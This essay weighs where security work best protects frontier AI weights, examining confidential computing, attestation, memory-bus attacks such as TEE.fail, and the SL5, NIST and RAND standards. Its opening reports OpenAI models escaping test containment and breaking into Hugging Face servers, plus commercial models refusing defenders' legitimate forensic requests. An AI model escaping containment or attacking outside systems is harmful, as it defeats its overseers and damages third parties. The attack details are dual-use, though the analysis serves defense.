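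Even so, this half of the incident strongly supports working at the developer. The tests ran on virtual computers in the cloud, but OpenAI chose the safeguards, received the warnings and had the authority to stop the tests. The person on call on June 27 had a chance to intervene that no security engineer at a host had. A host that can't read its customer's data would probably have struggled to recognize the problem. The more a developer limits its host's access to its data, the more it has to rely on its own staff to notice when a model misbehaves.

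One more engineer at OpenAI might not have prevented the breach, since people there had seen the signs and the company didn't act on them. For the most severe alerts, OpenAI now requires staff to pause the activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. It is also tightening isolation and restricting access to the internet and model weights. Under these rules, an engineer there has more power to intervene than the on-call staff exercised in June.

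Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, reported that the company's AI-assisted monitoring had detected the intrusion. Hugging Face closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced stolen credentials before it knew whose models were responsible. OpenAI connected its models to the intrusion only on July 20, a day after an alert of its own. OpenAI had failed to contain its models, and Hugging Face's security staff stopped the attack on Hugging Face's systems.

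This supports security work outside AI developers, but only indirectly supports it at their hosts. Hugging Face was defending its own systems, not OpenAI's weights or the cluster the models ran on. Its defense was also far from perfect. Axios reports that the models ran code on 41 of its production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They moved through several internal clusters over a weekend. Hugging Face later improved its alerts so that a serious one would reach a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

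When Hugging Face's staff tried to analyze the attack with leading commercial models, the models' safeguards blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The staff switched to an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, and ran it on their own machines. An AI developer's security decisions can therefore help or hinder defenders at other companies.

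### What a developer cannot inspect

People who favor work at hosts and chipmakers can reply that all the developer's controls depend on machines it can't fully check. Software enforces a two-party rule, so a person who can replace that software or read an accelerator's memory may not need anyone's approval. A cap on outgoing data doesn't stop someone from walking out with a storage drive. Read-only access to the operator's systems doesn't keep the operator's technicians away from the servers. The scenario in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, in which a host's own espionage team steals Claude, relies on this kind of physical access.

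Renting bare metal solves only part of the problem, because the firmware stays in place between customers. Nanos and colleagues point out that some Nvidia network cards contain a complete small computer, and that wiping the server doesn't wipe the card. A developer that takes over a used server has to trust the host to have cleaned both.

Confidential Inference would make the developer less dependent on the host but more dependent on the chipmaker, because a server's proof that it is trustworthy comes from its hardware. The developer can check the proof's digital signature, but it can't inspect the inside of every chip it rents. An engineer at the chipmaker who finds a flaw in that mechanism could protect every developer that relies on it. People who argue that the developer's own team matters most tend to overlook this influence.

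The reply shows that a developer's team can't protect a model alone, but not that the next security engineer should work somewhere else. That depends partly on which failures are most likely. In the Hugging Face incident, and in the case of the contractors who used Mythos Preview without its filters, the weaknesses were mostly in systems and access that the developer controlled. Theft by a host is still hypothetical. These cases suggest that a developer's team currently has more to fix, but few incidents are known, and a successful theft or a tampered part may have gone unnoticed.

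Developers have acknowledged that they can't deal with their hosts' security through individual contracts. Anthropic pointed out in *Frontier Model Security* that US cloud providers supply the infrastructure that many frontier developers use. It suggested that governments require certain security practices from both the AI companies and the cloud providers they buy from. Anthropic expected this to have much the same effect as regulating the whole market, and thought governments could do it before that regulation was ready.

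## The view that outside standards and public research matter most

Anthropic suggested that governments require security practices from cloud providers, and someone would have to specify those practices. People who favor work at standards bodies and research institutes argue that hosts install the protections their customers pay for or their regulators require, and that chipmakers add security features when enough buyers want them. On this view, people who write the standards, or fund research into protections that nobody sells yet, can influence many companies at once.

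A common standard would also outlast any single contract. If Anthropic left SpaceX's data centers, a SpaceX security engineer's work wouldn't carry over to Claude's next host, but a requirement on every host of a frontier model would still apply there.

### The IAPS recommendations

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), one of the think tanks that 80,000 Hours recommends as an employer, has made this case to policymakers. For IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, Erich Grunewald and Asher Brass Gershovich drew on interviews with and input from 21 experts in cyber and hardware security. They concluded that the data centers now under construction are not on track to withstand the most capable states, and that security costs less when builders include it from the start. They also expect companies to spend too little on it, because a breach harms others too. They made four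 recommendations to Western governments:

1. Develop a security standard for AI data centers, starting with current best practice and adding levels for state attackers later. Governments could make it a condition of purchases and exports, and companies could use it to demonstrate their security to investors, insurers and customers.
2. Fund research that the market neglects, such as protecting chips against eavesdropping on their emissions, securing hardware supply chains and keeping weights from leaving a site. In the US, the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, could create two program manager posts for this.
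3. Set up a way for AI companies and governments to share information about security incidents and near misses. Most AI companies don't have to report incidents. OpenAI did not tell the authorities about a significant breach in 2023 because it judged that the attacker had acted alone.
4. Find out which important data-center components come from China, and move their production to more trusted places.

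The US advocacy group ARI (2026) asked for some of the same things in August 2026, including information sharing and research on infrastructure security. It also wants the government to designate the AI sector as critical infrastructure.

These recommendations would create few jobs, but some of those jobs could be very influential. A DARPA program manager decides which security research gets money, and two such people could shape what chipmakers can offer years later.

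But the research recommendation also supports work at chipmakers. In a side-channel attack, a spy measures a chip's power use or electromagnetic emissions to infer secrets such as encryption keys. IAPS thinks today's AI hardware is probably poorly defended against such attacks, and notes that independent researchers have difficulty studying the hardware because manufacturers keep their designs private, so a side-channel expert might make more progress at Nvidia than with a public grant.

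### What existing standards miss

The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) compares the security standards that data centers most commonly follow with the needs of a site that trains frontier models. The standards include SP 800-53, a large catalog of security controls from NIST, the US government's standards agency, and SOC 2, an audit framework for service companies. The think tank found that the standards work well in the settings they were written for, which did not include AI training.

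Ordinary security relies heavily on inspecting traffic as it enters or leaves a network, but the heaviest traffic in a training cluster runs between accelerators, over links with no inspection point. Even if there were one, monitoring tools might not keep up with the volume, and stopping a training run to investigate an alarm wastes expensive computing time.

Existing standards also do not adequately cover checkpoints. An ordinary backup policy treats a checkpoint as a means of recovery, but a thief can use it as a complete copy of the model. The management network is another concern, since an intruder who controls it could spread across a whole cluster. Few standards outside classified settings deal properly with electromagnetic emissions.

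Until a dedicated standard exists, the Foundation for American Innovation advises operators to start with NIST's strictest general set of controls and add an overlay, a document that adapts those controls to a particular setting. It also advises them to protect checkpoint storage and management networks as they do their most sensitive systems, and to agree on names and response plans for incidents such as stolen weights or a sabotaged training run. NIST is already preparing overlays for different uses of AI, which organizations can adopt in full or in part. The think tank wants to extend that approach to the machines AI runs on.

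Its analysis covers only training sites with a single owner and a single tenant, so it leaves out many of the rented and shared machines on which frontier models run. According to the paper, so few companies sell AI hardware that buyers have limited power to set conditions, which means chipmakers may not build what customers demand. A standard could help by getting many buyers to ask for the same features at the same time, but a developer desperate for chips may buy them without those features.

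### Four new documents

At least four newer documents are meant to fill the gap. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), published in July, is the first draft of NIST's SP 800-239. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a preliminary standard that the SL5 Task Force released in March to prepare developers for the highest of RAND's five security levels. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) sets out a design for sites that run finished models. RAND also has an SL3 standard, which appears in the program of NIST's July workshop (NIST, 2026).

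| Document | Covers | Attacker assumed | Status | Who must carry it out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST draft SP 800-239 | Computing, storage, access and management systems, for training and serving | No set level; discusses criminals, industrial spies, insiders and states | First draft; comments closed September 25, 2026; voluntary for companies | Mainly the data-center operator |
| RAND SL3 standard | No published text found | Presumably RAND's SL3 attackers: criminal syndicates, industrial spies, insiders | RAND presented it on July 22, 2026 | Probably developer and host together |
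| SL5 standard | Training, research and internal use of the most sensitive models | Comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion | Version 0.1, March 2026 | Developer, with data-center builders and chipmakers |
| RAND inference design | Running finished models at purpose-built sites | The most advanced states | Published design; RAND urges prototypes | Whoever builds the site, and its component suppliers |

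Guo and Tomlinson began with NIST's guidance for supercomputers and worked out how AI data centers differ. They left buildings, power, cooling, supply chains and staff to a parallel effort, although they discuss tampered parts and insiders as threats. Their broad recommendations include logging users' questions and the model's answers to catch anyone copying the model by training another one on its output. They also recommend using hardware that checks firmware before running it and requiring a person's approval before a model goes into service.

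On rented machines, these duties can fall to different companies. Anthropic would keep the logs for its own service, while Amazon runs the equivalent systems on Bedrock. The chipmaker and the host have to cooperate on firmware checks. Guo and Tomlinson's draft also gives more attention to availability than the SL5 document does. It covers floods of costly requests, hardware failures that halt a training run, and defective chips that silently give wrong results. But the draft is an analysis that NIST intends to use as the basis for later guidelines, so a host can't yet be certified for following it.

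Much less is known about the SL3 standard, for which the workshop program gives only a name and a presenter, RAND's Jair Aguirre. The standard may build on the SL3 measures that RAND listed in 2024. The host is usually responsible for some of these, such as sweeps for hidden devices. The SL3 standard could matter sooner than the stricter SL5 standard, since Thiergart estimated in 2025 that most frontier developers were only then moving toward SL3.

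The SL5 draft is far more demanding. It contains 43 controls in 10 families of the SP 800-53 catalog, and this version includes only measures that take years to prepare. It calls for systems that handle the most sensitive weights to be kept in "weight enclaves", each inside a single facility and on a network with no outside connection. Hardware limits how fast data can leave an enclave, so that even an undetected thief would need too long to take the weights.

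The paper sets no exact limit. At about half a megabit per second, enough for roughly 10,000 words of plain text each second, a two-terabyte model would take a year to copy out. That limit could suit a developer that uses a model for its own research, which is the paper's main case. A public service such as Bedrock couldn't work this way, because its users have to reach the model from outside.

Many of the other rules affect whoever builds and runs the data center. Racks that process the protected models need shielding that weakens electromagnetic emissions by 100 decibels, to one ten-billionth of their power. Only people with the highest clearance under the task force's own vetting scheme may enter protected areas unescorted, so a visiting Nvidia technician without that clearance would need an escort. Two authorized people must be present in these areas at all times.

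Chipmakers get some of the hardest tasks. The control on purchasing lists six security features that developers should require in their contracts for accelerators, and nine other controls depend on those features. The six include memory that the accelerator can block the host from accessing, even when the host has full control of the server, and encrypted links between chips. Developers can demand these features and test them on delivery, but only the company that designs the chip can build them in.

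The enclave rule also conflicts with how some companies train. Guo and Tomlinson describe how Microsoft links distant data centers with dedicated fiber so that they can work on one model almost in real time. The SL5 draft bars direct connections between enclaves at different sites and requires large transfers between them to be made on encrypted drives. Thiergart and colleagues admit that this might make such training infeasible. They ask for evidence on whether long-distance links can be made safe enough, which engineers at a company like Microsoft are well placed to provide.

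RAND's inference design is easier to achieve because the site only runs finished models, with fixed software, limited connections and few people allowed in. The design divides the system into strictly separate parts, links them with data diodes, which let data through in only one direction, and uses mathematical proofs to check the rules for passing data between parts. RAND recommends such sites for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, but accepts that the restrictions make them unsuitable for most other uses.

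According to RAND, proven technology is already enough to build a secure site that runs fixed software. Such a site is easier to lock down than one where researchers train a model and keep changing their code, which may explain why the SL5 paper predicts that the necessary chip features will take years. But RAND advises interested parties to begin detailed design and prototyping, so a tested site is still some way off.

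The most demanding documents thus assume isolated sites that developers or governments would mostly have to build for the purpose. Guo and Tomlinson discuss machines that several customers share, but they don't say which attackers a host must be able to stop. A strict standard for shared clouds could protect models where many now run, and people who know how those clouds work would have to help write it.

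### What experts would put first

*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, July 2026) offers some evidence on which of these projects deserve priority. It draws on interviews with leaders from industry, government and civil society, followed by a workshop to refine the results. More than 20 people contributed to its two rankings, one by importance and one by cost-effectiveness.

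A national strategy to deter other states from stealing or sabotaging AI ranked first in importance, and better sharing of incident information ranked second. Confidential computing ranked fourth, and a tamper-proof module for storing and protecting weights ranked eighth.

The cost-effectiveness ranking differs considerably. An open collection of trusted security tools and guidance came first, specifications for top-tier red-teaming (in which security experts attack a system to find its weaknesses) came second, and plans for responding to incidents came third. Neither confidential computing nor the weight module made the top six. Information sharing did well on both lists, coming sixth on this one, which supports the third IAPS recommendation.

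These results give some support to both views of where to work. Outsiders can write guidance, specifications and response plans without a chip factory or a data center, and the experts thought such projects gave good value. The two hardware projects are important but apparently expensive, and they need engineers at chipmakers and hosts. However, the experts ranked projects rather than jobs, and a project can be excellent value overall but gain little from one more person.

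Some of the study's authors disclose that they could profit from its recommendations. Gekker, Dan Lahav and Omer Nevo work for Irregular, which sells red-teaming, security assessments and audits to AI developers and governments, and Lahav and Nevo own part of it. According to the disclosure, the recommendations on red-team specifications, audit protocols, public-private partnerships and broader security standards could bring Irregular business. Irregular's researchers also helped design the interviews and the workshop. Another author, Everett Smith, co-founded Watertight AI, which makes tools for overseeing AI agents and could gain from the recommendations on agents.

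RAND showed independent reviewers the full disclosure, then had them check whether these interests had influenced the method or the results. That is a reasonable safeguard, but the second-place ranking of red-team specifications still deserves some caution. The disclosure does not list confidential computing or the weight module among the recommendations that would benefit either company, so this concern applies less to their high ranking for importance.

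Agreement between the study and the other documents is also weaker evidence than it looks, because many of the same people worked on them. Brass Gershovich co-wrote both the IAPS report and this study. The SL5 authors thank three of the study's other authors for their contributions.

### Who has to write and build the requirements

Standards protect AI only if companies follow them, and RAND has described four ways to get them to do so. A government could enforce standards on developers of high-risk models, or it could require authorization before its agencies use a developer's AI. An industry consortium could certify companies that comply. Or companies could regulate themselves, with government providing more standards, intelligence and technical advice to help them.

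The two government-led options are aimed at developers, so a host would mostly encounter them through its customers' contracts. The SL5 draft also relies on contracts, and expects suppliers to pass the requirements on to their subcontractors. Checking compliance is another problem. Under the draft, a company's own chief security officer or site security manager approves its facilities, and the draft lists as an open question whether this provides meaningful assurance.

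People who favor jobs at hosts and chipmakers reply that standards depend on engineers at those companies to make the requirements realistic and then carry them out. NIST's workshop on July 22 and 23 partly supports this view. Lowell Wofford of AWS compared security in supercomputing and AI, and helped lead the discussion of computing infrastructure. Alex Dent of Qualcomm spoke about confidential computing, and two speakers from HPE, which makes servers, discussed ways to verify protected machines. An L. Wofford, presumably the same person, also co-wrote the supercomputer guidance that Guo and Tomlinson used as their starting point.

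The program lists no speakers or session chairs from Nvidia, Google, Microsoft, Oracle, OpenAI or Anthropic, though some of their staff may have attended or sent comments on the draft. If these companies are contributing little, an employee who persuaded one of them to take part could do more for the standard than another author at a think tank.

The SL5 Task Force has stronger links to developers. Its draft thanks security chiefs or their deputies from OpenAI and Anthropic, and the security chief of the neocloud Fluidstack. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* also includes chip providers and data-center operators among the participants. But the draft's list of people thanked by name, which was still incomplete, includes no current employee of Nvidia, AMD or any of the three biggest cloud companies.

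Engineers can do standards work while employed at a host. The task force's technical group has about 100 members, including security engineers from developers and colocation providers. For some people, the best arrangement may be a job at a host or chipmaker that allows time for standards work.

The need for insiders is most urgent in chip design. Thiergart and colleagues warn that hardware security features take years to develop, and that buyers have to state their needs while a chip's architecture is still open. Buyers can't add features once the design goes to the factory. The task force wants SL5 to be achievable by 2028 or 2029, but isn't sure that suitable accelerators will exist by then. The March draft already specifies what chipmakers should build, so an engineer who gets those features into the next generation of chips may now achieve more than someone who improves the draft's wording,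 provided the chipmaker gives security staff a say in the design.

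## Can the hardware keep the host away from the weights?

The SL5 draft calls for chipmakers to provide accelerator memory that the host can't read, even with full control of the server. Nvidia already sells a version of this in its confidential computing features. If it worked perfectly, a host's espionage team could have physical possession of the server and still not get Claude's weights. Security would then depend on trusting the chipmakers' engineers instead of the cloud company's staff, and some of the most useful security jobs might move to the chipmakers too.

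That shift is only partly complete. Nvidia's design holds up well against an administrator with only software access, but much less well against a technician who can open the server.

### From a key in the chip to a running model

An Nvidia GPU can't provide this protection alone. It needs an Intel or AMD processor that can run a confidential virtual machine, whose memory the processor encrypts with a key that the host's software never holds. The developer's software runs inside that virtual machine and uses the GPU from there. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, and Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025), in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, describe most of the process. For a model on one H100, it goes roughly like this:

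1. At the factory, Nvidia burns a unique secret key into the GPU, where only a security processor inside the chip can read it. Nvidia also issues a certificate for that key.
2. When the GPU starts, a small program that nobody can change checks Nvidia's signature on the next piece of firmware before running it, and so on up the chain. The GPU also records measurements, which are short codes that change if the firmware or settings change. The processor measures the virtual machine in a similar way.
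3. The driver in the virtual machine and the GPU agree on a shared secret. They derive 44 keys from it, for different kinds of traffic between them.
4. The GPU signs a report of its measurements. This is attestation. A verifier checks that the signature traces back to Nvidia, asks an Nvidia service whether the certificate is still valid, and compares the measurements with values Nvidia has approved.
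5. The developer's key server checks the reports from the processor and the GPU. If both pass, it sends the key that decrypts the weights, sealed so that only this virtual machine can open it.
6. The virtual machine decrypts the weights, encrypts them again for the GPU, and leaves them in a shared area of memory. The GPU collects and decrypts them.
7. The GPU computes on the decrypted weights in its own memory, behind a firewall that blocks the host. A reset afterward wipes the memory and destroys the keys.

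The developer keeps the most control at step 5. *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a version of this step that the company OPAQUE released in September 2026. Each launch requires an answer to a single-use challenge, so a host can't reuse an old report. The developer can also withdraw access later, though that wouldn't recover a copy someone had already decrypted. OPAQUE says it ran the exchange on an H100 and on AMD and Intel servers at two cloud companies. Its public test suite uses made-up certificates and skips the GPU's cryptographic check, so passing all 91 tests shows only that the logic works.

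Several kinds of engineer build and check these steps:

| Step | Who builds it | Who checks or operates it |
|---|---|---|
| Root key | Chipmaker's hardware and manufacturing security staff | Chipmaker's certificate service |
| Measured start-up | Chipmaker's firmware engineers | Host's firmware team, which installs updates |
| Confidential virtual machine | Intel or AMD, with the host's virtualization engineers | Security researchers at hosts and universities |
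| Attestation | Chipmakers, which also publish the approved values | Developer, or a verification service it trusts |
| Key release | Developer's security team or a specialist vendor | Developer |
| Encrypted links | Chip designers and driver engineers | Host, which has to buy compatible parts and turn the feature on |
| Computation | Chip designers, and the developer's own engineers | Developer for its own software; few people outside Nvidia for the rest |

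Staff at hosts do some of the checking that chipmakers need. Gu and colleagues cite Google security teams' reviews of AMD's protections in 2022 and Intel's in 2023. A few engineers at the chipmaker can also matter a lot. By its own account, a small group at Nvidia came up with the GPU version of these protections after working on a feature that protects Hollywood films from copying. The group asked for the necessary hardware late in the H100's development, and the other teams found a way to include it.

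### What the developer still has to trust

Nvidia signs the firmware, issues the certificates, publishes the approved measurements and runs the service that checks whether a certificate is valid. Anyone who could misuse Nvidia's signing keys could therefore make malicious firmware pass the checks. Intel or AMD has similar power over the processor. The developer also has to trust that nobody tampered with the parts before installation.

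The software inside the virtual machine needs protection too, because it handles the weights before they reach the GPU. An attacker who breaks into it can bypass the GPU's protection. Many companies manage their servers with Kubernetes, software that starts and supervises programs across a cluster. Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues (2026) point out in *EnclaveX* that a Kubernetes administrator can use an ordinary command to open a session inside a confidential virtual machine, with full control of it. If the host runs Kubernetes for the developer, that administrator may work for the host.

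EnclaveX releases keys only to a program that has passed its own attestation, and turns off the functions that could copy the program's memory. This narrows the gap, but someone has to install and maintain the extra layer. The problem would be worse on a service like Bedrock, where Amazon's team operates the model. Hardware could keep that team away from the weights only if the developer, rather than Amazon, decided which software received the key.

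Nvidia's design restricts the management controller, one of the host's powerful tools. Nertney and Mandakolathur write that in confidential mode, the GPU blocks every path from that controller to a customer's data and gives it only basic information about the card's health. Confidential mode also disables the debugging port and the performance counters, which a spy could use to infer what the GPU is doing, but it can't stop the host from switching the machine off.

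### What outside researchers could and couldn't test

Gu and colleagues at IBM Research and Ohio State University wanted to know whether Nvidia's system does what Nvidia says. They found very little technical documentation. Nvidia publishes overviews and some of its driver code, but the firmware and much of the other software are closed. So they pieced the design together from Nvidia's patents and talks, and from the messages they could intercept between the open and closed parts.

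Even basic facts were hard to establish. In an Nvidia talk, engineers said one security processor handled attestation, but in the patents a different one did. Both are inside the trusted part of the chip, so the difference may not affect security, but an outside reviewer can't be sure which code to examine.

The team then tested a single H100 in a server with AMD processors. They began with the GPU's control registers, small stores of settings and status information that the host can normally read. Of the roughly 4.2 million addresses they tried, 7.94 percent returned a value other than zero or an error in normal mode, compared with only 0.02 percent (1,042 fields) in confidential mode. The firewall clearly works, but Nvidia hasn't documented what most of these registers do, so the team couldn't tell whether those still readable are harmless.

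They also examined six kinds of traffic between the virtual machine and the GPU. They found these weaknesses:

- The contents of commands to the GPU were encrypted, but their headers weren't. A host could follow the commands and might be able to reorder, repeat or drop some.
- Large transfers took longer than small ones, which could reveal their size.
- When the GPU reported that it had finished wiping memory, nothing protected the signal against tampering.
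- Some of the signals that coordinate shared memory were also exposed, although signatures on the commands should stop an attacker from running altered ones.

None of these gave the team any weights, but they couldn't check the most important path. Weights normally travel to the GPU through CUDA, Nvidia's software for running programs on its GPUs, and the relevant parts of CUDA are closed-source. Gu and colleagues could see which keys CUDA requested and reason about what it should encrypt, but they couldn't confirm that it encrypted everything. They reported their findings to Nvidia.

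This supports IAPS's point about private designs and strengthens the case for security work inside Nvidia. A large customer such as Google or Microsoft might also negotiate access for its own reviewers.

### Does GPU memory hold the weights in readable form?

Two papers appear to disagree about whether weights are encrypted in GPU memory. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, write that weights stay encrypted throughout, including in GPU memory. Jain, Go and Mahajan (2026), in *CloakLM*, write that the GPU controls who may read its memory but does not encrypt its contents.

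As Jain and colleagues say, the H100 does not encrypt its high-bandwidth memory, and the B200, the Blackwell chip that Asad and Grunseid tested, almost certainly doesn't either. The H100's designers left this memory unencrypted because it is in the same sealed package as the processor, where common spying devices can't reach it. Nertney and Mandakolathur say that on both Hopper and Blackwell chips, data enters protected memory, where the GPU decrypts it before computing. They list encrypted connections for both generations but never claim that the high-bandwidth memory is encrypted. Asad and Grunseid mention encryption only as background and say that they did not audit any security property.

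The answer does vary by product:

| Nvidia product | Between processor and GPU | Between GPUs | In the GPU's memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 and H200 (Hopper) | Encrypted | Unencrypted in the eight-GPU mode | Readable by the GPU; firewall blocks the host |
| B200 (Blackwell) | Encrypted | Encrypted, for up to eight GPUs | As on Hopper |
| RTX PRO 6000 (Blackwell) | Encrypted | Not applicable in the single-GPU mode | Memory chips are outside the package, and traffic to them is encrypted |
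| Vera Rubin NVL72 | Inside one protected domain | Inside the same domain, for 72 GPUs | "Protected", with no public claim of encryption found |

The entry for the RTX PRO 6000, from Nvidia's release notes, shows that Nvidia can encrypt GPU memory when it thinks an attacker could tap the connection, though that card's memory is much slower than a B200's. Jain and colleagues think encrypting high-bandwidth memory would slow every use of the weights too much.

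To read that memory directly, a thief would have to open the chip package and probe tiny connections inside it. Gu and colleagues consider this difficult and likely to destroy the chip, and Nvidia does not promise to protect against it. A state that badly wanted the weights might still try. Jain and colleagues propose scattering the weights around the memory so that a raw copy is hard to reassemble. They say this makes theft harder but does not keep the weights secret, and would fail against someone who fully controlled the server's software.

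The row for Vera Rubin relies on marketing material, Nvidia's *Confidential AI Solutions*, which promises a single protected domain covering 72 GPUs, 36 processors and the links between them. That would suit frontier models, which are usually too large for one GPU. Support for the current racks of 72 Blackwell GPUs has been slower. Super Protocol (2026), a vendor in this field, lists them as expected to get a "confidential bare metal" mode, which would require customers to build and harden the whole software stack themselves, including the operating system. Frontier developers that already rent bare metal may have the staff to do this, but few other customers would.

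### Attacks through the memory slots

Encrypting the connections stops some attacks. Jain and colleagues cite earlier research, Hermes, that reconstructed a complete model by recording the traffic between a processor and a GPU. In confidential mode, the recorded traffic would be mostly encrypted.

The processor's own memory has proved easier to attack. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University published TEE.fail, an attack that uses a device placed between a memory module and its slot. The Hacker News (2025) reported that the parts cost under $1,000. The attacker must also control the server's operating system. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) reports that the whole attack takes about three minutes. Two related attacks had come out a few weeks earlier.

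| Attack | Access needed | Cost of equipment | What it defeated | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM (2025) | Physical access to older DDR4 memory | About $50 | Intel's SGX, which protects single programs, and AMD's SEV-SNP | Intel and AMD: outside the scope of their protections |
| WireTap (2025) | Physical access to DDR4 memory | Under $1,000 | SGX, including its attestation keys | Intel: outside scope |
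| TEE.fail (2025) | Physical access to current DDR5 memory, and control of the operating system | Under $1,000 | SGX, Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP; through them, Nvidia's GPU protection | Intel: outside scope; AMD: no fix planned |

TEE.fail works even though the memory is encrypted. Intel (2025) explains that when there are few possible values, an observer can build a dictionary matching encrypted values to their originals. TEE.fail used this to extract secret keys, including attestation keys from fully updated machines that Intel's system still rated as trustworthy.

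With a stolen attestation key, an attacker can make an unprotected machine look protected. The researchers showed that they could run AI workloads without protection and still pass Nvidia's attestation. They didn't need to break the GPU, because it relies on the processor's confidential virtual machine, and an attacker with the key can fake that part of the evidence. Pogorelec notes that a signature can't reveal whether someone has extracted the key from the hardware. A developer's key server would therefore receive valid signatures and could send the attacker the key for the weights.

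The thief might not need to touch the developer's own server, because a key from another genuine machine could serve the same purpose. A developer can reduce this risk by accepting only processors that it knows are in a guarded hall, but it may have to rely on the host to identify them. Revoking a stolen key helps only after somebody notices the theft.

AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says that physical attacks were never within the scope of SEV-SNP, which is a fair statement of what AMD promised. But that scope excludes the attacker in Habryka's scenario. In their ordinary work, a host's staff can reach the memory slots, and on most rented machines they control the operating system beneath the virtual machine. An outside hacker would find both kinds of access hard to get.

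The companies' promises are also inconsistent. Nertney and Mandakolathur listed protection against devices on the memory connection as one of Nvidia's goals, but Nvidia depends on Intel and AMD to protect that memory, and neither promises to stop such a device. A customer who read only Nvidia's white paper could easily have expected more protection than the full system provides.

For now, protecting the weights takes both confidential computing and physical security at the host. Guards, cameras and sensors that detect an opened server protect the memory slots, and therefore the keys that attestation depends on. Chip designers could remove much of this weakness with memory encryption that never produces a repeated pattern, but this would probably use extra memory or slow the processor.

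Some attacks don't require opening a server. Gu and colleagues cite a dozen publications since 2022 that examine or break the Intel and AMD protections, many of them through software. Chipmakers can often fix those flaws with updates, which hosts then have to install quickly. Side channels are harder to rule out. Gu and colleagues also cite researchers who spied on GPUs through electromagnetic emissions, caches and flaws in how GPUs divide work between users. Most of these attacks need direct access to the GPU, so they become a serious threat mainly after someone has broken into the virtual machine. The system that Schambach and colleagues describe is not meant to stop side-channel attacks.

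### What the protection costs

Developers will be reluctant to use this protection if it wastes a large share of their chips' capacity. Asad and Grunseid measured the loss on one server with two Intel processors and eight B200 GPUs. They ran each test twice on the same machine and disks, changing only whether the confidential modes were on.

A well-configured system lost about 1 to 3 percent of its throughput when answering users' requests. In the main test, MiniMax-M2.7, a model with 229 billion weights, lost about 1.5 percent on four GPUs and 3 percent on eight. With the software as shipped, losses could reach 30 to 40 percent.

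Most of the avoidable slowdown came from how the software sends work to the GPU. Each instruction to start work took about 12 microseconds longer in confidential mode. One ordinary setup sent about 185 of these instructions per step of output, adding about 2.2 milliseconds. This is close to the measured delay of 2.28 milliseconds, on a step that had taken 4.51 milliseconds. Bundling the instructions removes most of this delay, as does moving a slow copying task into the background, a change Asad and Grunseid had to make to the software themselves. Engineers can therefore make a security feature practical to use by improving such software, even if they find no security flaws.

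The slowdown from encrypting traffic between GPUs is harder to avoid. The eight-GPU system lost about 14 percent of its speed when it wrote short answers of 256 tokens (pieces of words). At 2,048 tokens it lost only a few percent, because most of the heavy traffic comes before the first word. During training, GPUs exchange data constantly. Encryption made each training step 11 to 13 percent longer in two tests, and 24 percent longer in a third that used less precise numbers to save time.

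Asad and Grunseid both work for Confidential.ai, which appears from its name to have a commercial interest in reporting small losses. They do report their bad results, and Nvidia also found minimal losses when it tested another model, though Nvidia sells the chips. Schambach and colleagues found much larger losses on an H200, where a small model lost 63 percent of its throughput when handling one request at a time and 35 percent when handling 64. Asad and Grunseid saw similar losses of 34 to 39 percent with a small model before they fixed the software. Much of the H200's loss may therefore have been avoidable too, but the chips and software differ too much to be sure.

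Asad and Grunseid didn't test the case that matters most for frontier training, which is thousands of servers working together. Confidential mode blocks the direct path between a GPU and the network, so data have to pass through the processors on both sides. The encrypted path to each GPU carried about 10 gigabytes a second in their tests, a fifth of what a 400-gigabit network connection can carry, so the slowdown could be severe. They expect newer hardware that encrypts the direct path to solve the problem, but it wasn't ready on the system they used.

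Overhead is no longer a good reason to serve models without the protection, at least on one Blackwell server. Even so, 3 percent of a $10 billion computing bill is $300 million, and a developer that can't get enough chips may prefer to keep the capacity. It is still unproven that the overhead is low enough for large training runs.

### What Amazon and Google build themselves

Anthropic can't rely on Nvidia's protection alone, because it also runs Claude on Amazon's Trainium chips and Google's TPUs. Anthropic's 2025 paper on confidential inference, written with the security company now called Irregular, also covers accelerators that lack a confidential mode. For these, a small trusted program on a protected processor decrypts the data and passes it to the accelerator. This works on more chips, but the developer then has to trust the accelerator and the connection to it. The paper describes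 a design and its risks, but doesn't show that Anthropic already serves Claude this way.

Amazon's main protection is Nitro, the design behind its modern cloud servers. Nitro moves networking, storage and management onto separate cards that Amazon designs, and gives staff no way to log in to the server underneath a customer's virtual machine. Staff can send only a limited set of commands, which Amazon logs and which don't reveal the customer's memory. The security firm NCC Group reviewed the design in 2023 and found no gaps that would undermine Amazon's claims. Amazon has since said that a newer system for running models on its Bedrock service also gives operators no access.

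This partly supports the commenter who told Habryka that AWS staff can't read customers' data. Nitro should protect well against a curious or bribed administrator acting alone. It gives less assurance against a theft ordered by Amazon's leaders, because Amazon writes Nitro's firmware and controls the keys that sign it. Amazon therefore largely vouches for its own machines, whereas a separate company vouches for a machine that uses an Nvidia GPU in confidential mode.

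Much less is public about the accelerators. Amazon said in 2024 that it planned to extend Nitro's encrypted path to its Trainium2 chips. In 2025, Google introduced a service that runs its Gemini models on TPUs inside attested environments, to keep users' data private even from Google. This shows that TPUs can work within such a system, but it doesn't establish that an outside developer renting TPUs could keep its weights from Google. An engineer at either company could do valuable work by opening the protections to independent checks, as Intel's and AMD's partly are.

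### Who uses it for frontier models

The clearest public case is Google's. In 2025, Google and Nvidia announced that customers could run Gemini in their own data centers on Blackwell GPUs in confidential mode. Google would be putting its weights on machines that others own, so it has a reason to want the hardware to protect them. OpenAI argued in 2024 that accelerators should keep weights encrypted until they reach the chip, but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has publicly confirmed that its main models run this way.

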